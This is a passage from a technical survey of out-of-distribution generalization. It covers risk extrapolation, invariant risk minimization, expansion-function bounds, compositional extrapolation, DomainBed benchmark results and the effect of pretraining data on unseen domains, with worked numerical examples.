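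*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* observes that most of the volume of a high-dimensional object lies near its boundary, so ordinary test points tend to fall outside the hull of the training points. It argues that domains also vary in many ways at once, so a new one will often lie beyond the known ones. This is a good reason to expect real targets outside the hull of distributions. Whether a bound still holds there depends on which of the three changes moved the target outside.

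## Assumptions that extend a guarantee beyond the hull

Source data fit both worlds for $c$ equally well, so a guarantee outside the hull needs an assumption that excludes one of them. Researchers have proposed several such assumptions, which differ in how they fail and in whether they cover new proportions, new labels or new inputs.

### Going further in the same direction

If two sources differ, one can assume that new domains differ from them in the same direction, only more so. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* turns this idea into a training method called REx. It considers affine combinations of the $k$ sources in which no weight falls below a limit $\lambda_{\min}\le0$. The risk of a fixed hypothesis on $\sum_i\lambda_iD_i$ is still $\sum_i\lambda_iR_{D_i}(h)$ when some weights are negative. In the worst case, every source except the one with the highest risk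 has the lowest permitted weight, so

$$\max_\lambda\sum_i\lambda_iR_{D_i}(h)=(1-k\lambda_{\min})\max_iR_{D_i}(h)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_iR_{D_i}(h).$$

If the source risks are 0.1 and 0.2 and the lower limit on the weights is $-0.5$, the worst case gives the smaller risk a weight of $-0.5$ and the larger a weight of $1.5$, for a total of $1.5\times0.2-0.5\times0.1=0.25$. With a limit of 0, the worst case is the larger source risk, 0.2.

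Any target that is such a combination has at most this risk. The combination is of joint distributions, so the domains need not share a labelling rule. In *Colored MNIST*, for example, the colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two sources and 10% of the time in the target. The shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three domains and nothing else differs, so the target is exactly 8 times the second source minus 7 times the first. A rule that follows the colour has source risks of 0.1 and 0.2, so its target risk is $8\times0.2-7\times0.1=0.9$. A rule that follows the shape has a risk of 0.25 in all three domains. Worst-source training therefore selects the colour rule, but REx selects the shape rule for any limit below $-0.5$.

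As the limit falls, the objective increasingly penalizes differences between the source risks. A simpler variant minimizes the sum of the source risks plus a multiple of their variance. Either version may have to raise the source risks, here from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.25. In the Colored MNIST experiment, the variance version reached 68.7% accuracy on the target, compared with 22.3% for worst-source training, though some of the reported results come from settings tuned on the target.

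In the running example, extrapolation can go no further than the target "$a$ only", or $1.125D_1-0.125D_2$, because going beyond it gives $b$ a negative probability. If weights can go as low as $-0.5$, the bound also covers a "domain" that produces $a$ with probability 1.3 and $b$ with probability $-0.3$. The bound still holds for real domains, but it is looser than necessary. For $h_1$, it is 1.3, although no risk can exceed 1. No combination of the sources can give $c$ positive probability, because both give it zero.

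With more sources, the same limit can be too strict in one direction and too loose in another. The REx paper describes four sources with two yes-or-no features, where the first feature is present with probability 0.4 or 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1 or 0.9. With a limit of $-0.5$, one extreme combination gives the features probabilities of 0.2 and $-0.7$. The second value is invalid because a probability can't be negative, while the first could be lower and still be valid.

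### A game with many new domains

For a single target, extrapolation looks hardly more difficult than interpolation, since in both cases the worst target is one of $k$ extreme combinations. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, look for a difference in a repeated game. Each round has three steps:

1. The player chooses the model's parameters $\beta_t$.
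2. An adversary chooses weights $\lambda_t$, which define the next target as a combination of the known sources.
3. The player suffers the risk $f_t(\beta_t)$ on that target and learns the function $f_t$ before the next round.

The player's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(\beta_t)-\min_\beta\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(\beta),$$

the total loss minus that of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round approaches that of those parameters.

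Suppose first that the adversary may use only mixtures and that the risks are strongly convex (they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction). Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no player can keep the regret below order $\log T$, even with full knowledge of the sources. The exception is when one set of parameters is best on every source, which makes their lower bound zero. ERM, which here minimizes the total risk on all domains seen so far, achieves regret of order $\log T$.

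For example, suppose the label is always 1 in one source and always 0 in the other, and the inputs carry no information about the source. Under squared loss, ERM predicts the average of the labels so far. If it first predicts 1/2 and the adversary alternates between the sources, its regret is about 1.8 after 100 rounds and 2.9 after 10,000, when its total loss is about 2,500.

Negative weights make the game much harder because subtracting one convex risk from another can produce a non-convex function with several local minima. If the adversary sees $\beta_t$ before choosing its weights, it can make any player's regret grow in proportion to $T$. If it must fix all its weights in advance, the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt T$. A noisy version of ERM achieves this rate by adding a random linear function of the parameters to the total risk before minimizing it, but it needs a way to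 minimize non-convex functions.

That requirement is hard to avoid. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that even against a sequence fixed in advance, it is NP-hard to make regret grow more slowly than $T$. They construct two simple risks whose affine combination encodes the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network such that no two are connected. A player who achieved such regret could estimate the size of that set to within a factor of 2, which no polynomial-time algorithm can do unless P = NP. They describe the computational gap between mixtures and affine combinations as exponential.

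However, the hard cases all depend on negative probabilities. The game assumes that the loss on every example is strongly convex. The risk on a real domain averages these losses with non-negative weights, so it is strongly convex too. The combined risks in the proofs are not strongly convex, so they cannot be risks on real domains. If the adversary may choose only affine combinations that are real distributions, and the gradients are bounded, ordinary ERM again has regret of order $\log T$. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that their combinations may not be distributions and treat them as reweighted risks. Their result therefore shows that the REx objective can be hard to optimize, but not that real domains beyond the hull are hard to predict.

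ERM is minimax optimal here only in the sense that no method has a better worst-case *rate* of regret. It can still do badly on the next domain. Suppose the label is always 1 in the first 99 domains and always 0 in the hundredth. ERM outputs 1 in the last round and suffers the maximum loss of 1, whereas an output of 1/2 would have lost only 1/4. Its total regret is still only 0.26, because the best fixed output, 0.99, also loses nearly 1 on the last domain. The guarantee suits a company that enters many new markets and gets labelled reviews from each, but not one that wants a safe model for its first travel reviews.

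### Features that predict the label everywhere

Another assumption is that some features predict the label in the same way in every domain. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of recognizing cows, which most photographs show on green pasture. The animal's shape identifies it anywhere, but relying on the pasture doesn't help when the cow is on a beach.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains an encoder $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that takes the encoded input. The pair is *invariant* if $w$ is the best classifier for $\Phi$ on every source. For the squared loss, inputs with the same encoding must then have the same average label in every source. Among all invariant pairs, IRM chooses the one with the lowest total source risk. If the invariance extends to the target, $w$ is also the best classifier for the encoded features there, however much the other features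 change.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical example. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the label $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. One source domain has $\sigma^2=10$ and the other has $\sigma^2=20$. The table gives the best linear predictor of $Y$ for each choice of features and its squared error.

| Features used | Coefficients, $\sigma^2=10$ | Coefficients, $\sigma^2=20$ | Squared errors |
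|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the first predictor is invariant, meaning it is the same in both sources. If something in a new domain sets $X_2$ to a million, the predictors that use both features are wrong by about 900,000 or more, while the invariant predictor is unaffected. But in a new domain where $X_2$ behaves as it does in the sources, the invariant predictor's squared error is 11 to 21 times as high as theirs.

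The example also shows a weakness of REx. The invariant predictor has very different risks on the two sources because the label is noisier in one of them, while the unstable predictors have nearly equal risks. Equalizing the risks therefore favours the wrong predictor. Experiments in the REx paper confirm that the method does poorly when noise differs between domains, whereas IRM still performs adequately.

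IRM does not help when the domains already share a labelling rule. An encoder that leaves the input unchanged is then invariant, so IRM reduces to ERM if the model class contains the best predictor. Invariance also does not determine the label of $c$, because the prediction still depends on the code that the encoder assigns to $c$.

### How many sources invariance needs

The original theory of IRM covers linear encoders and classifiers. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) summarizes it as showing that a solution that is invariant on the sources remains invariant on all domains, under certain conditions on how the data arise and on the sources, including that the sources are numerous and varied enough. A result by Arjovsky and colleagues suggests why many sources are needed. A linear predictor with parameter vector $v$ is invariant exactly when $v\cdot\nabla R_{D_i}(v)=0$ for every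 source $i$. Each source thus contributes one equation, so a few sources leave many solutions when $v$ has thousands of parameters.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calculates how many source domains IRM needs in a simple model. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and the features are normally distributed. The stable features have the same relation to the label in every domain, but the means and variances of the $d_e$ unstable features depend on the domain. The learner sees a linear transformation of all the features and has unlimited data from each source. If there are more than $d_e$ sources, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the stable features. With $d_e$ sources or fewer, its solution relies on unstable features, and some predictor that uses *only* unstable features has a lower source risk than the predictor IRM is meant to find.

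For example, suppose two unstable features have variance 1, and their means are $(2,1)$ times the label in one source and $(1,2)$ times the label in the other. Their sum has a mean of 3 times the label in both sources, so it looks stable, and its sign gives the right label 98% of the time. In a target with means of $(-2,-1)$ times the label, it is right only 2% of the time. A third source with means of $(1,0)$ times the label would have shown that the sum is unstable, and no other weighted sum of the two features looks stable in all three sources. In general, each source adds one equation for the weights, so with $d_e$ unstable features, $d_e$ sources are not enough to rule out every weighted sum that only looks stable. For images, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far more unstable features than sources.

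With a non-linear transformation, even many sources don't help unless they roughly cover the possible domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses the stable features wherever the sources have data and the unstable ones elsewhere. Its IRM objective is nearly optimal because training data rarely fall in the regions where it uses the unstable features. On a sufficiently different target, it makes the same predictions as ERM on almost every input, and if the unstable relations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. They extend their results to several variants of IRM, including the variance version of REx.

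The REx paper requires fewer sources but makes stronger assumptions. The learner must observe all the causes of the label directly, the relations must be linear, and the noise in the label must be the same in every domain. Three sources per input variable are then enough, each holding that variable at a different value. If a predictor gives a variable the wrong coefficient, its squared error is a quadratic function of the value at which a source holds that variable. A quadratic function takes any given value at most twice, so the risks cannot be equal across all three sources.

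The exact IRM condition is also hard to compute in practice, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the classifier with a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the model's output. They then penalize the model if changing this number would lower the risk on some source. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) uses two-bit inputs to show that this condition is weaker than the exact one.

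For instance, suppose the label and both bits are each $+1$ or $-1$. The first bit equals the label 90% of the time in every domain, and the second equals it 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. The best invariant predictor outputs 0.8 times the first bit and has a squared error of 0.36 in every domain. Another predictor outputs 0.956 times the first bit if the bits agree and 0.294 times the first bit if they disagree. Rescaling its output does not improve it on any domain, so it passes the practical test. Its errors on the two sources are 0.24 and 0.30, so training selects it over the invariant predictor. In a target where the second bit equals the label only 10% of the time, its error is 0.76.

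This predictor violates the exact condition, because when both bits are 1, the average label is 0.98 in one source and 0.95 in the other. The 2021 paper proves that two sources are enough to determine the truly invariant predictors in such cases, so the failure does not come from having too few sources. Adding more would not correct it, since the false predictor passes the practical test on every domain of this kind.

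### Limiting how much features can vary

Few real features are perfectly invariant. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, assume instead that a useful feature that varies little between the sources varies only moderately elsewhere. Their theory uses two quantities, both based on a distance between distributions such as total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event:

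- The *variation* of a feature is the largest distance between its distributions in any two domains, given the same label.
- Its *informativeness* is the distance between its distributions given different labels, taking the smallest value over the domains and averaging over pairs of labels.

An *expansion function* $s$ limits how much variation can grow. It is increasing, $s(x)\ge x$, and $s(x)$ tends to 0 as $x$ does. The problem is *learnable* if, for some $s$ and some threshold $\delta$, every feature with informativeness of at least $\delta$ on the sources satisfies

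$$\text{variation over all domains}\le s(\text{variation over the sources}).$$

In *Colored MNIST*, colour has a variation of 0.1 across the sources and 0.8 once the target is included, so $s(0.1)$ must be at least 0.8. Raising the informativeness threshold enough to exclude colour would also exclude shape, because colour's informativeness is 0.6 and shape's is only 0.5. If colour matched the label equally often in both sources, its variation there would be 0 and no expansion function could account for the target. Ye and colleagues give a similar example, in which colour determines the label perfectly in the sources and the relation is reversed in the target.

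For a model whose last layer is linear, they prove that the worst risk over all domains exceeds the worst source risk by at most a constant times $s(V)$. Here $V$ is the largest variation over the sources of any weighted sum of the model's features, with the weights scaled to length 1. Looking at features one by one would not be enough. Suppose that, whatever the label, two features are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, always with the same sign in one domain and always with opposite signs in the other. Neither feature varies by itself, but their sum is never 0 in the first domain and always 0 in the second. (Ye and colleagues' own example does not quite work, because one of its features reverses its relation to the label.)

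For models with an arbitrary last layer, the bound is proportional to

$$s(V)^{a^2/(a+d)^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $a$ is larger when their distributions are smoother and have thinner tails. With $d=512$ and $a=2$, a value of $s(V)=0.01$ becomes 0.9999, so the bound says almost nothing. For normally distributed features, $a$ can be much larger than $d$, and the exponent approaches 1.

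Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For a broad class of expansion functions, there is a problem in which the best classifier with source variation $V$ loses at least a constant times $s(V)$ on new domains. The two bounds use different distances, so they do not match exactly, but they suggest that any general guarantee must depend on $s$.

The difficulty is that $s$ describes the unseen domains. To see how $s$ looks in practice, Ye and colleagues plotted about two million features from networks trained on the *OfficeHome* images. No expansion function fitted all the features, because some uninformative ones were nearly constant over the sources but varied elsewhere. An expansion function did fit once they set an informativeness threshold of 0.15 or more. But they needed images from the unseen domains to draw the plot.

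A learner can still reduce $V$. *HYPO* (2024) trains an encoder to place inputs with the same label close together, whichever source they come from, and to keep different labels apart. Bai, Ming and colleagues prove there that the training loss limits the variation over the sources. However, their informal statement of Ye and colleagues' bound leaves out $s$, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Low variation over the sources helps little if $s$ rises steeply, as it does for colour.

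### New combinations of familiar parts

Unlike the previous assumptions, assuming that an input consists of familiar parts that combine in a known way can determine the label of a completely new input. Netanyahu and colleagues apply this to inputs that can be added and subtracted, such as positions. They write a new input $x$ as a training input $x'$, called the anchor, plus a difference $\Delta=x-x'$. They choose an anchor for which a similar difference occurs between two training inputs, so the anchor and the difference are both familiar and only their combination is new.

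They also assume that the label is a sum of a fixed number of products, each with one factor that depends on the difference and one that depends on the anchor:

$$h(x)=\sum_{j=1}^pf_j(\Delta)\,g_j(x').$$

For example, $h(x)=x^2$ has this form with $p=3$, since $(x'+\Delta)^2=x'^2+2x'\Delta+\Delta^2$. A learner trained on inputs between 0 and 1 can predict the value at 1.2 from the anchor 0.7 and the difference 0.5, both of which occur in training.

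With a single product, this works like filling in a multiplication table. If three of the four entries in a $2\times2$ block are 2, 4 and 3, with 4 and 3 next to the missing entry, that entry must be $4\times3/2=6$. If the first entry were 0, the calculation would fail. The theorem therefore requires the known combinations to be varied enough, which it measures by a number $\sigma^2>0$. They must also cover the new ones in the way that the three entries cover the fourth, up to a density ratio $\kappa$. If the labels are at most $M$ in size and the squared error in training is at most $\sigma^2/(4\kappa)$, the target error is at most

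$$\kappa^2\Big(1+\frac{64M^4}{\sigma^4}\Big)\times\text{training error}.$$

This guarantee holds for inputs that no source produces, but the factor is large. With $\kappa=2$ and $M/\sigma=2$, the factor is 4,100, so a training error of 0.00001 gives a bound of 0.041.

The guarantee fails if the assumed form does not extend to the new inputs. A function that equals $x^2$ up to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards gives the same training data as $x^2$, but its value at 1.2 is 1 instead of 1.44. For an example in text, suppose "boring" scores $-2$ in book reviews and $-1$ in hotel reviews, and "It put me to sleep" scores $-3$ in book reviews. A single product of a phrase factor and a domain factor then predicts $-1.5$ for that sentence in a hotel review, which treats it as a complaint although it is praise for a hotel.

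### Learning along a hierarchy of domains

Yang and colleagues study domains that arrive in a fixed order, such as sums with more and more digits. They model this order as a *hierarchy*, a growing sequence of finite sets of inputs that eventually includes every input. At each stage, the learner knows the correct label of every input so far and has to find a rule that is correct on all the others. Their impossibility result from the previous section applies when the order is arbitrary, but for a fixed order they determine exactly what is possible.

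If the possible rules can be listed, even in an infinite list, a learner can always output the first rule that fits the labels so far. Each wrong rule listed before the true one mislabels some input, and the hierarchy eventually reaches that input. From some stage on, the learner is therefore right about every input, including those it has not seen.

But it may never be possible to tell that the learner has reached that stage. Suppose one rule labels every input 0, and for each $i$ another rule labels only input number $i$ as 1. After a thousand zeros, the learner outputs "always 0", but infinitely many other rules still fit. Yang and colleagues prove that the list must be finite for there to be a single stage by which the learner is certain to have found the correct rule, whichever rule that is.

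For infinite lists, the required stage can sometimes be bounded in terms of the rule's complexity. When inputs are ordered by length, the earlier formula gives such a bound for machines with $q$ states. For some classes of grammar, no computable function of the grammar's size bounds the required stage. The order of the inputs matters as much as the class of rules. For any infinite list and any growth rate, Yang and colleagues construct a hierarchy in which the required stage grows faster. A guarantee for longer inputs therefore does not extend to harder inputs of the same length.

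Limiting the number of mistakes is a more modest goal than finding the rule. In the example with a single 1, a learner that predicts 0 until the 1 appears makes at most one mistake, however late the 1 comes. Yang and colleagues cite a classical theorem that identifies the classes of rules for which a learner can always keep its mistakes within a fixed limit, whatever the order of the sequence. Like the regret bounds, this guarantee covers a long sequence with feedback, and it does not rule out a mistake on the domain that matters most.

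### Which assumptions source data can refute

A company can test some of these assumptions by withholding a source and treating it as the target. This test can refute an assumption only if the assumption is specific enough to imply something about the sources. Each assumption also has a vaguer version that no source data can contradict.

| Assumption | What would refute it | Version that source data cannot refute |
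|---|---|---|
| Every domain is an affine combination of certain sources, with weights above a given limit | a withheld source that is not | the target is an affine combination of all the sources |
| A given feature predicts the label in the same way everywhere | two sources in which the same value has different average labels | some feature is invariant (a constant always is) |
| Variation grows by at most a given $s$ | a withheld source on which it grows more | some expansion function exists |
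| The label is a sum of $p$ products | a withheld combination that doesn't fit | it is a sum of enough products |
| The rule belongs to a given class | labels that no rule in the class fits | the rule belongs to some class |

Arjovsky and colleagues call invariance "statistically testable", which is correct for the domains that supply data. In *Colored MNIST*, colour fails this test because it agrees with the label more often in one source domain than in the other. If the two rates had been equal, colour would have passed the test and still failed on the target.

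How strongly a passed test supports the assumption depends on how the sources were chosen. If they are random draws from the same meta-distribution as the target, and the company fixed the assumption before looking at them, then after ten passes the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, the same limit as for a fixed model. That limit does not apply if the sources were not drawn this way.

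## What tests on withheld domains have found

Withholding a domain is also the standard way to compare training methods. In a *leave-one-domain-out* test, researchers train on all but one of a collection's domains and measure accuracy on the one they left out. They repeat this for each domain and usually report the average accuracy. The experiments on *PACS* and *VLCS* described above followed this procedure.

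### Where a withheld domain usually lies

The withheld domain is rarely a mixture of the training domains. Suppose a classifier labels 99% of sketches as "sketch", but at most 1% of photographs, of paintings and of cartoons. It then gives that label to at most 1% of any mixture of those three. If the hypothesis class contains this classifier, the H-divergence from sketches to the convex hull of the other three domains is at least $2\times0.98=1.96$, close to the maximum of 2. Such a classifier probably exists when people can recognize the withheld domain at a glance.

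In *Colored MNIST*, the domain where the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time is an exact mixture of the other two, since $\tfrac78\times0.9+\tfrac18\times0.1=0.8$. When withheld, it therefore lies inside the convex hull of the training domains, whereas either of the other two would lie outside. The usual average over withheld domains combines these two kinds of test.

Targets at the same distance from the hull can differ in difficulty. *Rotated MNIST* consists of digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. Measured by how far the digits have to turn, each domain is 15 degrees from the nearest mixture of the others. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) withheld each angle in turn, and ERM misclassified 4.4% of the digits at 0 degrees and 3.3% at 75, against about 1% at the four angles in between. Training on angles on both sides of the target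 apparently helps, which this distance does not capture.

### DomainBed

Before 2020, researchers tested domain generalization methods on different data, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings, which made the results hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven image collections. Two contain digits, and the other five are *PACS*, *VLCS*, *OfficeHome*, *Terra Incognita* (wild animals photographed by fixed cameras in different places) and *DomainNet* (photographs, sketches, paintings and other kinds of picture).

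They compared ERM with eight other methods. For each method and withheld domain they tried 20 random settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. To choose among the settings, they used three rules:

1. Take the settings with the best accuracy on reserved examples from the training domains. This assumes that the target resembles the sources.
2. Withhold each training domain in turn and take the settings with the best average accuracy on them. This assumes that all the domains come from one meta-distribution.
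3. Take the settings with the best accuracy on the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid test, and they limited it to one look per setting, with no early stopping.

The table gives the average accuracy over the seven collections for ERM and the methods closest to the theory in earlier sections.

| Method | What it adds to ERM | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
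| ERM | – | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | more weight on sources with high loss | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| IRM | one classifier that is best on every source | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| DANN | an encoder that hides the source | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| CORAL | matching means and covariances of the encoded sources | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | another distance between the encoded sources | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

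None of the eight methods beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. Group DRO and IRM did slightly worse than ERM under the first rule, and at least three quarters of the gap comes from *DomainNet*, where they reached 33.7% and 35.7% against ERM's 41.2%. Group DRO may have given too much weight to the *DomainNet* domain made up of quick doodles, as it does to a source with noisy labels, but the averages are not enough to confirm this.

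The rule for choosing settings often mattered more than the method. On *Colored MNIST*, ERM averaged 52.0% under the first rule, close to what one would predict from the dataset's design. When colour agrees with the label in 90% of one source's images and 80% of the other's, the best predictor on the pooled data follows colour, which is right on only 10% of the target. With either other pair of sources, colour agrees with the label in at most half of the pooled images, so the best predictor follows shape, which is right 75% of the time. Averaging 10%, 75% and 75% over the three targets gives about 53%.

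IRM is meant to avoid the colour rule, but under the first selection rule it also averaged only 51.8%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings on the target, it reached 70.2%, against 58.5% for ERM. IRM could therefore find a better model, but a model that follows colour scores higher on validation data from the two colour-dominated sources. A learner without target data must rely on an assumption about the target to choose both the method and its settings.

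The second rule follows from the theory of randomly drawn domains, yet it gave lower averages than the first for every method. For ERM, *Colored MNIST* accounts for about four fifths of the difference. That dataset has only three domains, so when one is withheld for testing, the rule has to train on one of the remaining two and validate on the other, which is a very small sample of domains.

DomainBed's version of ERM also beat earlier published results. On *VLCS*, for example, it scored 77.4%, against 75.9% for the method of Albuquerque and colleagues. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, and note that other methods might gain as much from these changes. The table, which compares methods under equal conditions, is therefore better evidence than the comparison with older papers.

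They also question whether the collections are realistic, since someone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few. They suggest medical images from different hospitals or driving in different cities as more realistic tests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* adds that five of the collections have only four or six domains each, too few to compare how methods do on their worst domains. Averages can hide differences in worst-domain performance. Each turn also trains a new model on a different set of sources, so four good results come from four models, each tested on one domain.

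### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use DomainBed. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), for instance, follows its procedure on five of the collections and chooses models by their accuracy on the training domains. Researchers have also copied the design for other kinds of data. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes such a benchmark for motion-sensor data. Performance on it varied substantially with the network and the evaluation setting.

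A method's advantage over ERM can depend on whether the pretrained network is kept fixed. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) keeps the network fixed and trains only what comes after it. On image datasets, its method then beats ERM by an average of 2.1 points on *PACS*, 3.1 on *OfficeHome* and 4.2 on *VLCS*. The advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted the whole network and tested on photographs, the withheld domain of *PACS*. The new method reached 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. However, photographs left little room for improvement, because ERM had already reached 93.2% on them with the fixed network. Repeating the test with sketches would be more informative, because ERM with the fixed network reached only 37.6% on them.

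The largest recent comparison tested models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ERM with eight specialized methods by training 7,402 networks across 95 combinations of training and test domains. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose among these settings using only the training domains. They conclude that the specialized methods offer only marginal gains over ERM and that none is consistently best.

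The table shows part of the results for several training domains. JAT, the adversarial method, trains the encoder to hide which domain an input came from, so it is related to DANN and G2DM. MOOSA gives the network extra tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. The last column gives results for a model trained on the target domain itself.

| Task | ERM | JAT | MOOSA | Trained on target |
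|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens, video and sound | 59.8% | 63.0% | 63.8% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, video and sound | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

In these figures, the specialized methods seem to do a little better than "marginal" suggests. Across the ten averages that Dong and colleagues report for training on several domains, both MOOSA and JAT beat ERM every time, MOOSA by 1.0 to 8.3 points and JAT by 0.5 to 4.1. Eight of the ten averages come from the same two collections with different combinations of inputs, so they are far from independent. Still, the results for JAT are the best evidence here that hiding the domain can help under equal conditions.

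Methods usually differ from one another much less than they fall short of a model trained on the target domain. In the hardest domain for motor faults, ERM was right 42% of the time and MOOSA 51%, while a model trained on that domain was almost always right. The labels can therefore be predicted from the inputs, and the difficulty is learning to do so from the other domains. A distance-based bound with a large $\gamma$ allows for such a gap, but Dong and colleagues did not measure $\gamma$, so their results do not test the bound.

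### Pretraining that includes the withheld domain

A model can be exposed to a "withheld" domain during *pretraining*, an earlier round of training on a large general collection such as the ImageNet photographs. The networks in these image experiments are usually pretrained, which may be why the fixed network did so much better on photographs than on sketches. By the definition used here, photographs are not an unseen domain for a network pretrained on them, even if the later training data contain none.

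The problem is greater for models pretrained on web data. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, does far better on sketches and paintings than earlier models trained on ImageNet. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, asked how much of this success came from sketches and paintings in CLIP's training data. They call such pictures *renditions*, as opposed to natural images.

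One study removed near-duplicates from LAION, a collection of captioned web images, leaving about 200 million. It used 19,000 hand-labelled images to train classifiers that separate natural images from renditions, and set a strict threshold. At least 7.9% of the web images, or 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. An earlier study had removed images that closely resembled those in the test sets, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. Deleting the test examples from the training data is therefore not enough to make a domain unseen.

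Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP from scratch on training sets of equal size but different content. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong kind.

| Training set, 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
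| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the natural training images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point. Most of CLIP's success on renditions therefore depended on training on renditions.

Training on more natural images did not close the gap. On most of the rendition tests, the model without renditions stayed at about 0.4 times the accuracy of a model trained on the same number of random web images, for training sets from 4 to 57 million images. The theory of convex hulls may explain this, though Mayilvahanan and colleagues do not discuss it. A larger sample of natural images estimates the same domain more accurately but does not enlarge the hull. Adding renditions does enlarge it, possibly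 enough to include the target. On this reading, a large pretraining set extends the hull only to the extent that it contains new domains.

The experiment still found some generalization beyond the hull, since 17.8% accuracy is far better than guessing among hundreds of labels. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so the two domains share some useful features. However, part of the 17.8% may come from imperfect filtering. The classifier for natural images was correct for 98% of the images it selected in validation and 95% in a separate test, so between one and three million of the 57 million images may not have been purely natural.

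The same caution applies to text. If the company adapts a pretrained language model to book and kitchen reviews and finds that it also rates travel reviews accurately, the pretraining data may have included many travel reviews. The result supports using the model on travel reviews, but it is weak evidence that the model would work on a kind of product missing from the pretraining data.

### Whether more domains help

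Albuquerque and colleagues advise collecting diverse sources, since adding a source can only bring the hull closer to the target. But if the number of training examples is fixed, each new source leaves room for fewer examples from the others. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, tested how this tradeoff affects language models.

In one study, GPT-5-mini turned 110 neuroscience papers into eight types of exercise, including definitions, causal explanations, multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts) and critiques of a study's methods. Each run withheld one type as the target and divided 6,000 training examples equally among some of the others. The training examples came from the 88 oldest papers and the test questions from the 22 newest. The study comprises 751 runs on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Its domains are types of exercise based on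 the same subject matter, so the withheld domain differs from the training domains more in task than in topic.

For each target, Siboni and Rostami fitted the formula

$$\text{accuracy}\approx\mu+\sum_S\beta_Sz_S,$$

where $z_S$ is 1 if the training mixture includes source $S$ and 0 if not. They compared this with a formula that uses only the number of sources. The table gives the share of the variance in accuracy that each formula explained on mixtures left out of the fit, after removing differences between targets.

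| Information used | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | Mistral, 24 billion parameters | Qwen3, medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sources, linear | 11.4% | 0.3% | 15.3% |
| Which sources | 76.8% | 74.6% | 55.7% |
| Which sources and which pairs | 84.0% | 84.9% | 52.2% |

Knowing which sources the mixture contains is thus far more useful than knowing how many. For Qwen3, accuracy on causal explanations rose from 21.3% with one source to 36.4% with six, while accuracy on definitions fell from 32.0% to 29.0%. But the data cannot separate a benefit of having more sources from the average benefit of the sources that were added. The number of sources is $\sum_Sz_S$, so adding a constant $c$ to every $\beta_S$ and subtracting $c$ times the number of sources leaves every prediction unchanged.

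One unsuitable source can cancel the benefit of the others. Including critiques instead of an average source lowered Qwen3's accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.7 points. Training on all seven other types gave 22% on these questions, barely above the untrained model's 20%, but a mixture that left out critiques and two other types gave 34%. Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions of such differences before training the models they compared. Over eight comparisons, their predictions were off by an average of 2.3 points, while predicting no difference would have been off by 6.2. Mixtures chosen for the largest Qwen3 model also beat the full set of sources in 11 of 12 tests on smaller Qwen3 models.

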